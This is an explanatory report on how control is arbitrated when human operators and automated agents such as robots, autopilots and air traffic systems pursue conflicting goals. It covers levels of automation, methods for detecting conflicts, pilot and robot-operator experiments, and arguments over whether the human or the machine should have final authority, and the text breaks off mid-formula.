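# When humans and automated agents pursue conflicting goals: the mixed-initiative problem and how control is arbitrated

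## The problem: people and machines that can both act, with goals that clash

In a mixed-initiative system, a person and an automated agent can each take or give up control during the work. Examples include an airliner with an autopilot and a rescue robot that a firefighter steers from outside the building while the robot's software checks for obstacles. Engineers build such systems because people and machines are good at different things. Conflict arises when both can act but no single action satisfies the goals of both. The robot has only one set of wheels, so some rule or mechanism has to turn the competing commands into one action, a process called *arbitration*. If nobody has designed the arbitration, the result depends on which motor is stronger or which signal arrives later.

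An operator uses a joystick and a camera feed to remotely steer a robot that is inspecting a building after an earthquake. She sees a crack in a damaged wall but cannot judge its depth from where the robot stands, so she pushes the stick forward. The robot also runs an avoidance program, which stops the wheels when the range sensors detect an obstacle too close. If she needs the camera within 30 centimetres of the wall and the program keeps the robot at least 50 centimetres away, no position satisfies both. This is a *goal conflict*, a state in which no available action satisfies the goals of all *decision elements*, meaning every person, program or controller that chooses actions in the system. Whether goals conflict therefore depends partly on which actions are available. A zoom lens might remove this conflict without changing either goal, because the operator could then examine the crack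 from 50 centimetres away.

A program's "goal" is shorthand for the condition its designers built it to maintain, since the program itself wants nothing. So the case also involves the designers, who decided months earlier how close was too close and who cannot see the crack.

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2015 survey by Jiang and Arkin at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes robots that handle this conflict in different ways. Nielsen and colleagues built a robot to find two radiation sources in a building. The operator drove it by joystick, and the robot blocked any movement towards an obstacle it had detected. In Horiguchi and Sawaragi's system, the operator and the robot both applied force to the joystick, and the resultant force moved the machine. Few and colleagues made their robot slow down near obstacles but let the operator override its driving or turning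 at any time by moving the stick. At the damaged wall, Nielsen's robot would stop short, Horiguchi and Sawaragi's would go as far as the operator could force it, and Few's would, it seems, follow the stick.

### Who may start, who prevails, who answers

This report distinguishes three terms. *Initiative* is the power to start an action or a change of control without being asked. *Authority* is the right, granted by design or by rule, to have one's command carried out. *Responsibility* is being answerable for the outcome, whoever gave the command.

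The avoidance program has initiative, since it brakes without being asked. In Nielsen's design it also has authority over forward motion. No design gives it responsibility, because nobody can hold a program accountable. If the robot stops short and the wall later falls on a rescue team, the operator, her employer or the manufacturer will face the questions. A person can therefore be held responsible for an outcome she had no authority to change, and a designer who gives the program authority without considering responsibility will put someone in that position.

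Many operators no longer steer. Under *supervisory control*, a person sets goals for automation and monitors it while it does the detailed control. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, list the supervisor's tasks as planning the action, instructing the computer, monitoring it, stepping in when the automation fails or cannot handle the situation, and learning from the experience. They argue that automation moves people from handling the process to supervising it, rather than removing them from the system as its advocates tend to suppose. The robot's operator becomes a supervisor when she marks a point on a map and lets the robot drive there. Her goal can still conflict with the program's. If her point lies 30 centimetres from the wall, the program will stop the robot before it gets there.

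*Final Report and Recommendations for Research on Human-Automation Interaction* (Sheridan, Corker and Nadler, 2006) distinguishes *trading* control, where one party controls at a time and then hands off to the other, from *sharing* it, where both act on the task together. The joystick with two forces in it is an example of sharing, while a robot that locks the stick near walls and releases it afterwards would be trading control.

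A goal conflict tends to produce a compromise under sharing. If the system averages the operator's 30 centimetres and the program's 50, the robot stands at 40, which is too far for the view and too near for the safety margin, so both goals fail. Under trading, the operator and the program compete for control. If each has the right to override the other, each can take control back as soon as it loses it, and this repeated retaking is called a *conflict for control*.

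### A scale of automation, and where the robot falls on it

Engineers often describe how much a machine does by its *level of automation*, a position on a scale that runs from the human doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the human. Sheridan and Nadler trace the idea to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1979. The version that Sheridan and colleagues printed in 2006 has eight levels, in substance these:

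1. The person does the whole task without help from the computer.
2. The computer suggests several ways to do it.
3. The computer selects one way.
4. The computer carries out its selection if the person approves.
5. The computer carries out its selection unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
6. The computer acts by itself and must then inform the person.
7. The computer acts by itself and informs the person only on request.
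8. The computer selects, acts and ignores the person.

Other versions divide the same range into more levels; the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) uses ten.

The robot at the wall is at two levels on this scale. Steering is at level 1 because the operator does all of it. Braking is at level 6 if a warning light comes on when the program stops the wheels, level 7 if she has to open a log to learn why the robot stopped, and level 8 if the stick stops responding without explanation. A designer could lower the braking to level 5, where the screen would announce a stop in two seconds and offer a cancel button. At level 4, the robot would need her approval to stop, which would do no harm at walking pace but would be useless at higher speeds. Sheridan and colleagues allow for such mixtures by proposing separate scales for sensing, display, decision-aiding and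 control.

A more serious gap here is that the scale has no level at which the human selects an action and the computer vetoes it, which is what happens at the wall. At levels 4 and 5 the computer selects and the human approves or vetoes. Level 8 comes nearest, but it describes a program that ignores the operator altogether, while the braking program obeys her everywhere except within half a metre of an obstacle. A designer can therefore use the scale to describe how independently the braking works, but not to decide whose command should prevail at 40 centimetres. No level ensures safety by itself. Sheridan and Nadler found failures at different levels among the accidents they reviewed, and they recommend moving back towards manual control for anomalies that the higher levels cannot handle.

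### From conversation to robots

The phrase "mixed initiative" came from research on dialogue. The earliest use that Jiang and Arkin found was in 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. In that setting, taking the initiative mostly means steering the conversation. Later writers broadened the term. In 1998, Cohen and colleagues offered several senses, including controlling the flow of a conversation, exercising a power to perform a task towards solving a problem, and taking control of a conversation by presenting a goal to achieve.

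By the end of the 1990s, interface designers were arguing over whether software agents should do things for users or whether users should keep control through graphical interfaces. Marti Hearst, who introduced the 1999 essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, thought the new field might join the two camps. Her example was AIDE, a program for exploring data that suggested what to do next and also took the user's guidance. In the same collection, James Allen defined mixed-initiative interaction as a flexible strategy in which each agent contributes what it can do best. In the most general case, the agents' roles are "opportunistically negotiated between them as the problem is being solved". Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, also from 1999, defined mixed initiative as methods for interleaving the contributions of users and automated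 services, "aimed at converging on solutions to problems". It illustrated his approach with LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings.

Kortenkamp and colleagues brought the idea of mixed initiative to human-robot teams in 1997, as a way to plan tasks with traded control. Jiang and Arkin complain that for years afterwards, most roboticists either left the term undefined or borrowed a definition made for conversation. Jiang and Arkin define it as a strategy in which humans and robots on a team seize initiative from each other, or yield it, as the mission proceeds. That initiative can be anything from controlling the robot's low-level motion to choosing the mission's goals, and it counts as mixed only when every team member has the authority to intervene and take it.

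Eight of the sixteen systems in the survey failed that last condition because they had no initiative that both sides could seize. In some, the division of labour was fixed; in others, the human could interrupt the robot but not vice versa. Seven of the other eight let the human and robot contest a single element of the work, typically the robot's motion. As in the wall case, the most common reason for giving a robot any initiative was to let it protect itself from obstacles.

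The exception was an architecture by Adams and colleagues, in which both human and robot could intervene in goals, plans and execution. The robot monitored the operator's state through body sensors and could take over or abort the mission if it detected extreme stress or panic. The only explicit rule for conflicts was that the human gains the initiative. Read literally, this rule would return control to the panicking operator as soon as she objected.

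### What the early definitions take for granted

Allen wrote of "the problem" and Horvitz of converging on solutions, and both pictured partners who want the same result but have different strengths. Jiang and Arkin went further by letting the robot take over goal-setting, yet they too describe human and robot as contributing to a "common goal". A shared goal is a fair assumption for a program that helps a user schedule her own meetings. It fails in the wall example, where the goals conflict, and so does much of what rests on it.

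When goals conflict, the first thing to fail is Allen's principle for dividing work, which says that if the parties share a goal, whoever is better at a task should do it. The avoidance program may well be better than any human at staying 50 centimetres from walls, but that skill is no reason to let it prevail when the parties disagree about that distance.

Horvitz's principles run into a related difficulty. Teaching slides by Mutlu from spring 2026 still present them as the foundational framework for systems that act unasked. The principles centre on expected utility, meaning that a system should weigh the expected benefits of acting against the expected costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that pushing the robot forward once more carries a 10 percent chance of touching the wall, that contact loses 20 points, and that a clear view of the crack gains 10. For the operator, the push is worth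 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 points, so she pushes. The avoidance program has no term for the view, so its result is 0 − 0.1 × 20 = −2, and it brakes. Better sensors would not resolve the conflict, because both calculations already use the same odds and the same penalty for a collision. Somebody has to decide whose utilities to include before an expected-utility rule can settle the matter.

Partners with a common goal can negotiate until they find a solution, but parties whose goals conflict may never find one, so somebody has to provide an ending, such as a deadline or a default. Conflict also turns taking control from a form of help into a move against the other party, which invites a countermove. Such a contest in the cockpit of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya ended in a crash.

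The operator and the designer share the goal of a successful inspection, but that goal does not determine whether the distance should be 30 centimetres or 50. Sheridan and colleagues advise designers to treat tasks as a hierarchy of goals and to consider both the separate and the mutual goals of the parties, and a shared higher-level goal is often the basis for a settlement. Here, though, somebody must first decide how much risk to the robot a view of the crack is worth. If the designer left that out of the program, the program cannot work it out during the inspection.

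### More deciders: the air traffic plans of 2006

Two decision elements form only one pair that can clash, but modern systems often have many elements, spread over several organisations. The American plans for air traffic in 2006 are an example. A 2003 law had set up a Joint Planning and Development Office to plan the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NGATS), which was to carry many more travellers by 2020–2025. On 10 and 11 May 2006, some three dozen engineers, scientists, officials and pilots' representatives met in Arlington, Virginia, to discuss what research on people and automation the plans would need. *Report of a Workshop on Human-Automation Interaction in NGATS* (Sheridan, Corker and Nadler, 2006) records the discussion.

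Under the plans, an aircraft would fly an agreed four-dimensional trajectory, a path fixed in time as well as in space. Weeks before a flight, the airline's operations centre and the air traffic service would negotiate that path using a planning computer called the Evaluator. They would revise the plan at least once in the days or minutes before departure. The workshop counted six possible participants in any change forced by bad weather during the flight: the pilot, the sector controller, flow control, the airline's operations centre, a tactical computer and the Evaluator.

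Three parties' goals can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose an airline needs an aircraft at the gate by six, the pilot must stay out of a storm, and the controller has to keep the northern route clear for other traffic. The direct route is on time but runs through the storm. The northern route is on time and avoids the storm, but it is closed. The southern route is open and avoids the storm, but it is late. Each route meets the needs of two parties but not the third, so a designer who checked only pairs of parties would miss the conflict.

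The planners also could not assume that everyone wanted the same thing. Airlines have such thin profit margins, the National Research Council had observed eight years earlier, that fairly short delays can cause very large losses. Workshop participants asked how to settle questions of fairness between aircraft when saving time or fuel for one flight means a detour for another. NASA's research plan included the possibility that pilots would game the system. Yet the concept of operations for the national airspace repeated the assumption of 1999. Sheridan and colleagues note that it asserted humans and automation would work cooperatively, when nobody had yet defined their roles.

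The final report discussed *separation*, the job of keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Pilots would sometimes do this themselves, and at other times computers on the ground would do it, perhaps by sending control signals straight to the aircraft's flight management system. Sheridan and colleagues called these roles "dual, shared and possibly conflicting" and gave them critical priority.

Distribution also means the parties have different information. Some agreements on the airport surface might be made by voice, and the workshop asked how the planning computer would keep track of them. If the computer has no record of a spoken change, it will keep enforcing the old plan, and the pilots will see an apparent conflict of goals that is actually caused by missing information.

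Older evidence from outside aviation suggests that shared areas of control are dangerous. Sheridan and Nadler summarise Leplat's observations at an iron and steel plant, where accidents were more likely in areas where two or more controllers, human or automatic, ran the same process or met at a boundary. Their independent decisions could conflict there. In another case, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. The evidence comes from one plant, and the summary gives no accident rates, but it suggests that designers who look only for conflicting commands will miss cases where nobody acts.

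### What the workshop left open

The workshop produced mostly questions, which are still worth asking of any system with several decision-makers. What happens if the airline or the pilot rejects the computer's proposal, and how many attempts to modify it are acceptable? When should a human controller step in? May the parties trade money or slots? How does a negotiation end, and who has final authority, whether between humans and automation or between two humans? How far may a pilot stray from the agreed trajectory before the controller calls or an alarm sounds? Informed people considered these questions unsettled in 2006, and Sheridan and colleagues state that they were summarising a discussion, not drawing conclusions.

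Weeks before departure, refusing a proposed trajectory does little harm because the aircraft is on the ground and the talks can go on. Once it is in the air, it keeps flying while the parties negotiate, perhaps on the old trajectory and into the weather that prompted the proposal. A rule for rejection therefore has to specify what the aircraft does until they agree. The final report called for researchers to propose default policies and to draw on theories of negotiation and games, including the work of the mathematician John Nash. In Nash's theory of bargaining, what each side gets if the talks fail affects what it can hold out for, so whoever writes the default also gives one side an advantage.

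The robot also has a default. If the operator pushes while the program brakes, the robot stands still, so the program's command prevails. This outcome looks neutral only because a stationary robot seems to be doing nothing.

### The designer's tasks, in order

An expert panel at the US Volpe Center, with Sheridan among its speakers, urged designers to define the roles, responsibilities and authorities of people and automation at the start. The four highest priorities in its 2006 final report were analyzing tasks, allocating functions, shifting authority and responsibility as conditions change, and returning control from automation to humans. Work on a mixed-initiative system follows much the same steps.

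The designer begins by finding the conflict. Sheridan and colleagues recommend starting with an abstract analysis, before anyone decides whether a human or a computer will do each job. For the robot, this analysis would list "judge the depth of the crack" and "keep the robot intact" together, with the distance each requires, so the designer would see the gap between 30 and 50 centimetres before anyone wrote code.

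The next step is to decide who prevails when the person's and the machine's goals conflict, under what conditions, and who answers for the result. It makes sense to choose an arbitration method only after that. The designer may fix a priority in advance, as in Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, where higher layers of a robot's program can replace or block the signals of lower ones. Other options are to combine the commands, place a meta-supervisor above both parties to decide which prevails, or let them negotiate. If a team chooses the method first, it also decides who prevails, perhaps without realizing it. For example, a team that installs a ready-made avoidance program with priority over the joystick has given the program the final say without discussing it.

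Next, the designer decides how the operator learns that the program has taken control of the wheels and how she gets it back. The designer then tests the arrangement and usually has to return to the analysis, since Sheridan and colleagues expect task analysis and allocation to go through several rounds as a design becomes concrete. They describe a "Wizard of Oz" method for testing before the machine is finished, in which a person plays the part of the computer. For the robot, one colleague could hold the joystick while another watched the range reading and called out when to stop. If they disagreed at 40 centimetres, the disagreement would do no harm and would show the designer which case the rule had left out.

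## How to find out whether two decision-makers' goals conflict

A designer can find many goal conflicts on paper by listing every decision-maker and comparing the outcomes each would accept. The list has to include programs that act only when a fault triggers them and people who step in only in an emergency, because these are easy to forget. For each decision-maker, the designer records its goal, what it senses, what it can control and over what time span it acts.

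Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, describe an experiment with a ground robot at ISAE, an aerospace institute in Toulouse. An operator drove the robot by joystick to a metal target and tried to read a short message on each side of it. If the battery ran low, a safety procedure drove the robot back to base. An inventory for this robot would look roughly like this:

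| Decision element | Tries to achieve | Senses | Can move | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Read both messages | Video picture and status display | Wheels, by joystick | A mission of about four minutes |
| Return procedure | Reach base before the battery dies | Battery level, satellite position | Wheels, when the stick is free | The remaining charge |
| Obstacle avoidance | Keep clear of objects | Ultrasound range | Wheels, when the robot drives itself | The next few seconds |

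The next step is to treat each goal as a set of acceptable outcomes. If the operator accepts the outcomes in A, the program's goal allows those in B, and the machine can reach those in F, the goals conflict when no outcome is in all three sets. At the damaged wall, A was every distance up to 30 centimetres and B was every distance from 50 centimetres upwards, so no distance satisfied both goals. The ISAE operator needed the camera within 1.5 metres of the target. If the avoidance program stopped the robot at 0.5 metres, any distance between 0.5 and 1.5 metres would satisfy both goals, and the designer could rule out a conflict between them.

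It is harder to tell whether the goals of the operator and the return procedure conflict. The robot cannot stand at the target and drive away from it at once, but it could do both over several minutes if the charge lasted. Whether the goals conflict depends on the time span, so the designer should write a deadline next to each one. With more than two elements, the designer also has to look for an outcome acceptable to all of them, as in the example of the three flight routes.

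It also helps to know whether one party can take a resource, such as the wheels, from another that is using it. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, grade one party's control over a resource relative to another's. With *access*, a party can use the resource but must wait for the other to release it. With *pre-emptability*, it can take the resource from the other, and with a *control guarantee*, the other cannot take it back. If both parties can pre-empt, a conflict over control is possible before either has issued a command.

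### Four causes that look alike from outside

When a vehicle jerks between two courses, an observer can see that the commands are opposed but not why. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais define conflict by those commands, as a case where one action tends to take the system to one state while another tends to take it to a different state. They distinguish logical, physical and knowledge conflicts. Knowledge conflicts are worth splitting into wrong readings and outdated goals, because the two need different repairs.

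Incompatible goals are the simplest cause of conflict. For example, an aircraft is flying at 4,000 feet, and one controller has a target of 6,000 feet while another has a target of 2,000. Both have the correct reading of the current altitude, so better instruments would not resolve the conflict. Someone has to set a priority or a trade-off between the two targets.

Two controllers can also oppose each other while sharing a goal. In another of Pizziol and colleagues' examples, both have a target of 5,000 feet, but one estimates the current altitude at 6,000 and the other at 4,000, so the first descends and the second climbs. A priority rule would be a poor remedy because it might give control to the one with the broken altimeter. The designer should compare the readings, find the faulty one and give both controllers the same value.

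Sometimes a program pursues a goal that the person has dropped or never knew about. In July 2011 Ressac, an unmanned helicopter belonging to the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, was flying the first leg of a planned route when it began to rain. A safety pilot took over to land it and unintentionally flew it over the waypoint that ended the first leg, so the software moved on to the second. When the rain stopped and the pilot gave control back, the crew expected the helicopter to resume the first leg, but it headed for the second waypoint. They took this for a failure and, according to Pizziol and colleagues, began to panic. The remedy is for the program to display its current goal, announce every change to it and ask for confirmation when automatic flight resumes after manual control.

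The fourth cause is a shortage of a shared resource. For example, one controller needs thrust to climb and another needs thrust to turn, but the engine cannot supply enough for both at the required rates at once. The goals themselves are compatible. The designer can schedule the climb before the turn, reduce the climb and turn rates, or fit a stronger engine.

The designer can find out which cause is responsible by changing one thing at a time, in thought or in a simulator. The first step is to compare each party's current goal with what the other party believes it to be, which reveals outdated goals. The second is to give both parties the same readings, and the third is to suppose that the shared resource has no limit. If the commands still oppose each other, the goals are incompatible. More than one cause can be present, so it makes sense to repeat the check after each repair.

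### Two controllers on one variable

Suppose two controllers both adjust an aircraft's altitude x, in feet. The high controller has the target r1 and the low controller has the target r2. Each commands a rate of climb in proportion to its own error, with gains k1 and k2, and the aircraft follows the sum of the two commands:

x' = k1(r1 − x) + k2(r2 − x)

Here x' is the rate at which x changes. The altitude stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

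x = (k1·r1 + k2·r2) / (k1 + k2)

From any starting point, the distance to this value shrinks in proportion to e^(−(k1 + k2)t). With targets of 1000 and 600 feet and equal gains, the aircraft settles at 800 feet, which is 200 feet too low for one controller and 200 feet too high for the other. Whether the goals conflict depends on how much error each allows. An altitude of 800 feet satisfies both goals if each allows an error of 200 feet, but neither if each allows only 50.

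The aircraft is level even though the controllers are issuing opposing commands. With both gains at 0.1 per second, the high controller commands a climb of 20 feet per second and the low controller commands a descent of 20 feet per second. Doubling both gains doubles both commands and leaves the aircraft at 800 feet. Changing the gains moves the aircraft only if their ratio changes. If the high controller's gain is three times the low controller's, the aircraft settles at 900 feet.

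Many controllers also have *integral action*, which accumulates the error over time and so strengthens the command for as long as any error remains. Engineers add it because a proportional controller can leave a steady error when, for example, a constant wind pushes against it. With I1 and I2 for the accumulated terms and c1 and c2 for their gains, the system becomes

x' = k1(r1 − x) + k2(r2 − x) + I1 + I2

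I1' = c1(r1 − x)

I2' = c2(r2 − x)

The system has no resting state, because both accumulated terms would stop changing only if x equaled 1000 and 600 at once. The altitude can still be steady, because it depends only on the sum I1 + I2. With equal gains, x again settles at 800, where I1 grows by 200·c1 every second and I2 falls by the same amount, so their sum stays constant.

If c1 = c2 = 0.01 and the aircraft starts at 800 feet with nothing accumulated, then after t seconds the high controller commands a climb of 20 + 2t feet per second, and the low controller commands an equal descent. After 15 seconds each commands 50 feet per second, and the altimeter still reads 800. But every actuator has a limit. If the high controller can command at most 100 feet per second and the low controller at most 60, the low controller reaches its limit after 20 seconds. The high controller's command keeps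 growing, so the aircraft starts to climb and eventually settles at 1000 feet. Someone watching the altimeter would see 20 seconds of level flight and then a climb that nobody had just ordered. To catch the conflict in time, an engineer has to record each command separately and check whether the two keep growing in opposite directions while the altitude stays constant.

*PID Controllers, 2nd Edition*, a textbook on the standard industrial controller, explains that, in general, integrators in parallel create unstable subsystems that are neither controllable nor observable. It recommends keeping only one integrator, for instance by giving one of two motors proportional control alone. This works well when both motors have the same target. When the targets differ, the choice of integrator also determines which target is reached. If only the high controller integrates, the aircraft goes to 1000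 feet and stays there.

Two controllers can conflict even when they have the same target. The patent *Integrator management for redundant active hand controllers* describes an aircraft sidestick in which two motors turn one shaft and each motor's controller integrates its own error signal. The two integrators cannot both bring their errors to zero. This can happen when sensors disagree. In the altimeter example, if both controllers have a target of 5,000 feet but one altimeter reads 1,000 feet high and the other 1,000 feet low, they behave exactly like controllers with targets of 4,000 and 6,000 feet. Diverging commands therefore show that there is a conflict but do not identify its cause.

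A person who pushes harder the longer a machine resists behaves much like an integrator. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes the Nagoya crash as this kind of contest, in which each party treated the other's input as a disturbance to overcome. The equations also assume that both controllers act on current readings, and delay can make the same pair oscillate.

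### Finding a conflict as a blocked state

Equations suit goals that a designer can write as numbers. Ressac's crew, however, had lost track of which leg the software was flying. To model changes such as a switch from one leg to another, Tessier, Dehais, Pizziol and their colleagues use *Petri nets*, which are diagrams with two kinds of nodes. A *place* stands for a condition, such as "the autopilot is levelling off", and a token in it means that the condition holds. A *transition* stands for a change. It can fire only when its event occurs and all the places that feed it hold enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts tokens in the places that follow.

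Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, use one token for the autopilot's actual state and another for the state the pilot has reason to believe it is in, given the pilot's actions and the signals the pilot perceives. Suppose both tokens start in state S1. If the pilot presses a button, a shared transition moves both to S2. But if the autopilot changes state without any sign on the display, a *hidden* transition moves only its token. The shared transition can then no longer fire, because it needs both tokens in S1. A program can search the net for such *dead* transitions without a list of every possible mismatch between belief and fact.

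Ressac's case fits this scheme. When the helicopter passed the waypoint, the software's token moved to the second leg and the software sent a message to the ground station. On the human side of the net, that message could advance the procedure only if the crew's procedure was in automatic flight. The safety pilot was flying by hand at that moment, so the message had no effect. After the pilot returned control, the human token was still on the first leg, and the software would never resend the message needed to move it.

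The block can also occur on the machine's side. In an incident with an MD-88 airliner, the pilot set a target altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture. Near the target, the autopilot switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, which disarmed the capture. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode too. The autopilot needed one of those two modes to hold the target altitude, so when the aircraft reached it, the climb continued. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

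Pizziol and colleagues propose that the designer repair a hidden transition either by removing it, so that the state changes only by a shared decision, or by informing the other party when it fires. They add that the second repair is uncertain when the other party is human, because a person may miss or misread the signal.

The 2014 study tested the method on an autopilot the researchers had designed. Their net contained three transitions that could become dead, and they put ten light-aircraft pilots through all three situations in a flight simulator. In one, air traffic control told the pilot to level off beneath another aircraft, but the speed was within 5 knots of the maximum, so the autopilot started climbing at 1,000 feet per minute to slow the aircraft down. One pilot avoided the situation by slowing down early. Eight of the other nine climbed through the altitude and said afterwards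 that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the overshoot. In another, a brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot just before it reached its altitude. All ten pilots noticed, and seven corrected it in time. In the third, the autopilot levelled off during an ordered descent, and only one of the nine pilots who met the situation solved it.

These pilots had learned the autopilot's logic in a tutorial and had practised recovering from all three situations during an hour of training shortly before. Training therefore looks like a weak remedy on its own, although Pizziol and colleagues list it as the last of three remedies, after redesigning the mode logic and adding a display that explains what the autopilot is doing.

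The results support the method as a way of finding places to test. The net marked the three situations alike, but the pilots' success rates ranged from one in nine to seven in ten. The pilots also met the situations in a fixed order and under different workloads. The prediction depends on human judgement too. In the first situation, the display showed the new rate of climb in red, but the researchers considered the display poor and so counted the transition as one the pilot would miss. Pizziol and colleagues do not guarantee that the method finds every conflict.

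Checking for dead transitions can miss one important kind of conflict. When two parties can each take a resource from the other, control can pass back and forth forever without any transition being dead. Tessier and Dehais draw a separate net of authority relations in which this competitive state has its own place, and a designer should check for that state too. A net with simple tokens also can only represent a person as having seen a signal or not. Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming*, review later models that use gaze and heart data to estimate the probability that an operator has stopped noticing changes.

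### The robot that turned for home

The experiment with the ISAE robot shows that people can badly misread a conflict that the inventory makes obvious. Dehais and colleagues recruited 13 staff members who had operated robots before. Each sat indoors, without a view of the robot, and worked from its video feed and a status display. Training took 20 minutes and covered four possible faults. Operators were told to let the robot return to base immediately if its battery was low, and each practised this once.

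The robot drove itself to the search area and found the target. The operator took the joystick to read the messages, and the experimenter then triggered the low-battery event. The battery icon turned orange with a written warning below it, the word "Supervised" flashed twice to show that the robot was driving itself, and the mission display changed to "Back to base". Whenever the operator released the joystick, the robot drove towards base.

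Nine of the 13 operators kept taking back control of the robot. They had 50 seconds to notice the fault, but all nine said afterwards that they had seen none of the alerts and had not understood the robot's behaviour. Eye tracking confirmed that none of them had looked at the battery icon. The other four had looked at it, understood, and let the robot proceed. During the conflict, the nine spent 95 percent of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82 percent for the four. Their heart rates were about 17 beats per minute above resting, compared with 3 for the four.

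Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict produced stress and narrowed the operators' attention. This explanation is less solid than the count of nine, because every operator met the battery failure, so the study has no comparison group that did the same reading task undisturbed. The nine were also already looking more at the video and less at the rest of the screen before the battery failed. The conflict may have narrowed their attention, or people whose attention was already narrow may have missed the alerts. With 13 people and one kind of fault, the study cannot determine which explanation is right.

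*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) describes a companion experiment that tested a remedy. Twelve operators ran the same scenario with only the ordinary alerts, and eight persisted. (The two studies may share participants, so their counts shouldn't be added together.) For another 11 operators, the video disappeared for one second when the battery failed, an explanation of the robot's behaviour replaced it for three seconds, and the video then returned with the explanation overlaid for three more. The robot stood still throughout. All 11 understood what had happened, and ten let the robot go home, though Tessier and Dehais, describing the experiment a year later, report nine.

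This is good evidence that most of the opposition came from a goal the operators did not know the program had. It is weaker evidence for hiding the video, because the remedy also explained the robot's behaviour and stopped the robot. A plain message across the video might have worked as well. Dehais and colleagues would reserve the technique for highly hazardous situations in which ordinary alerts have failed, since hiding information can also be dangerous.

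The operator who persisted in the 2011 experiment understood the alert but believed that enough charge remained to finish reading the target. The dispute had shifted from an unknown goal to how much charge was left. A display comparing the minutes of driving left with the minutes needed to get home might have resolved it. If the display had shown too few minutes and the operator had still held the stick, more information would not have helped, and the robot would have needed a rule about whose command to follow.

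## How to decide who has the last word

An operator may understand the low-battery warning and still hold the joystick. More information cannot settle a dispute like this, so the designer has to choose in advance whose command prevails. Engineers have defended three answers: the human always has final authority, the machine may take over in emergencies that the designer has defined, or authority shifts with the situation.

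### The case for the human

The first answer is *human-centred automation*, an approach that Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, associates with Charles Billings and David Woods. Its main principle is that the operator keeps final authority, and only the operator decides when a task passes to the automation or back. According to Inagaki, this principle permits levels of automation up to the one where the computer acts only if the person approves. The next level, where the computer acts unless the person vetoes it in time, breaks the principle because a person distracted throughout the veto period would in effect have agreed.

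The main argument for the principle is that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen during a system's life. Even Inagaki, who rejects the principle as a universal rule, accepts that operators must complete the design by handling situations nobody anticipated. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) reports a talk in which Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 percent of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually handle them as routine. Accident records leave out these successes. But many malfunctions presumably give the crew time to think, so the figure is weaker evidence about emergencies that last a few seconds.

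Machines also fail, through broken hardware, software errors or bad data. If a computer may take control whenever its program detects a reason to, the operator has to watch the computer as well as do the original job. People may also work better when they can refuse the computer's changes. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, had forty novices perform an air traffic control task while monitoring gauges. A computer either suggested or imposed changes in how much of the traffic task it automated. During the automated periods, the novices controlled traffic better when the computer had only suggested the change. Clamann had expected the extra work of accepting suggestions to hurt performance on the more demanding mental tasks, but found no evidence that it did.

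Other laboratory results support machine authority. Harris and colleagues, whose work Inagaki reviews, found that leaving people to switch on automation might be less beneficial when the workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly, and that tired people were less likely to switch it on when they should have. So the evidence for human authority is strongest where changes are gradual and the person is rested.

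A designer who gives the last word to a crew also has to specify who in the crew has it. BCA's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019) describes some aircraft operators that give the captain sole authority to abandon a takeoff, and others that let either pilot call for it and require the other to comply.

### The case for the machine in an emergency

People tend to need help most when they have the least attention to spare for asking. William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids, argued in 1988 that someone with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. He concluded that the aid may have to start by itself when the person lacks that attention.

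Inagaki's example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had extended the speed brakes, panels that increase drag, to descend faster. When the ground alarm sounded, the pilot immediately pulled up and applied maximum thrust but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes together. This is an easy case for machine authority because the computer would have cancelled an old command to carry out the pilot's newer one. The example is less useful for deciding cases where the pilot still wants to do what the machine would prevent.

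*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. Shneiderman accepts that airbags, anti-lock brakes and implanted defibrillators act too quickly for a person to intervene, and asks that they be designed very carefully, tested extensively and monitored in use. He also defends interlocks, which block an action under fixed conditions. For example, a pilot can engage reverse thrust only when a landing-gear gauge indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. Some machine advice also takes priority over a person's in aviation, where pilots should follow a collision-avoidance system when it contradicts a controller.

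How much authority the machine should have also depends on what the designer wants to minimise. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. The procedure's expected duration was shortest when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it. The operator's mental workload was lowest when the computer acted at once and then informed the operator.

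In a car, the designer can choose between a warning and automatic braking. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare the two for a driver who has not reacted when the vehicle ahead brakes hard. A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen: the computer detects the danger, it detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver responds in time. If the computer's errors are independent of each other,

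P(prevented by warning) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

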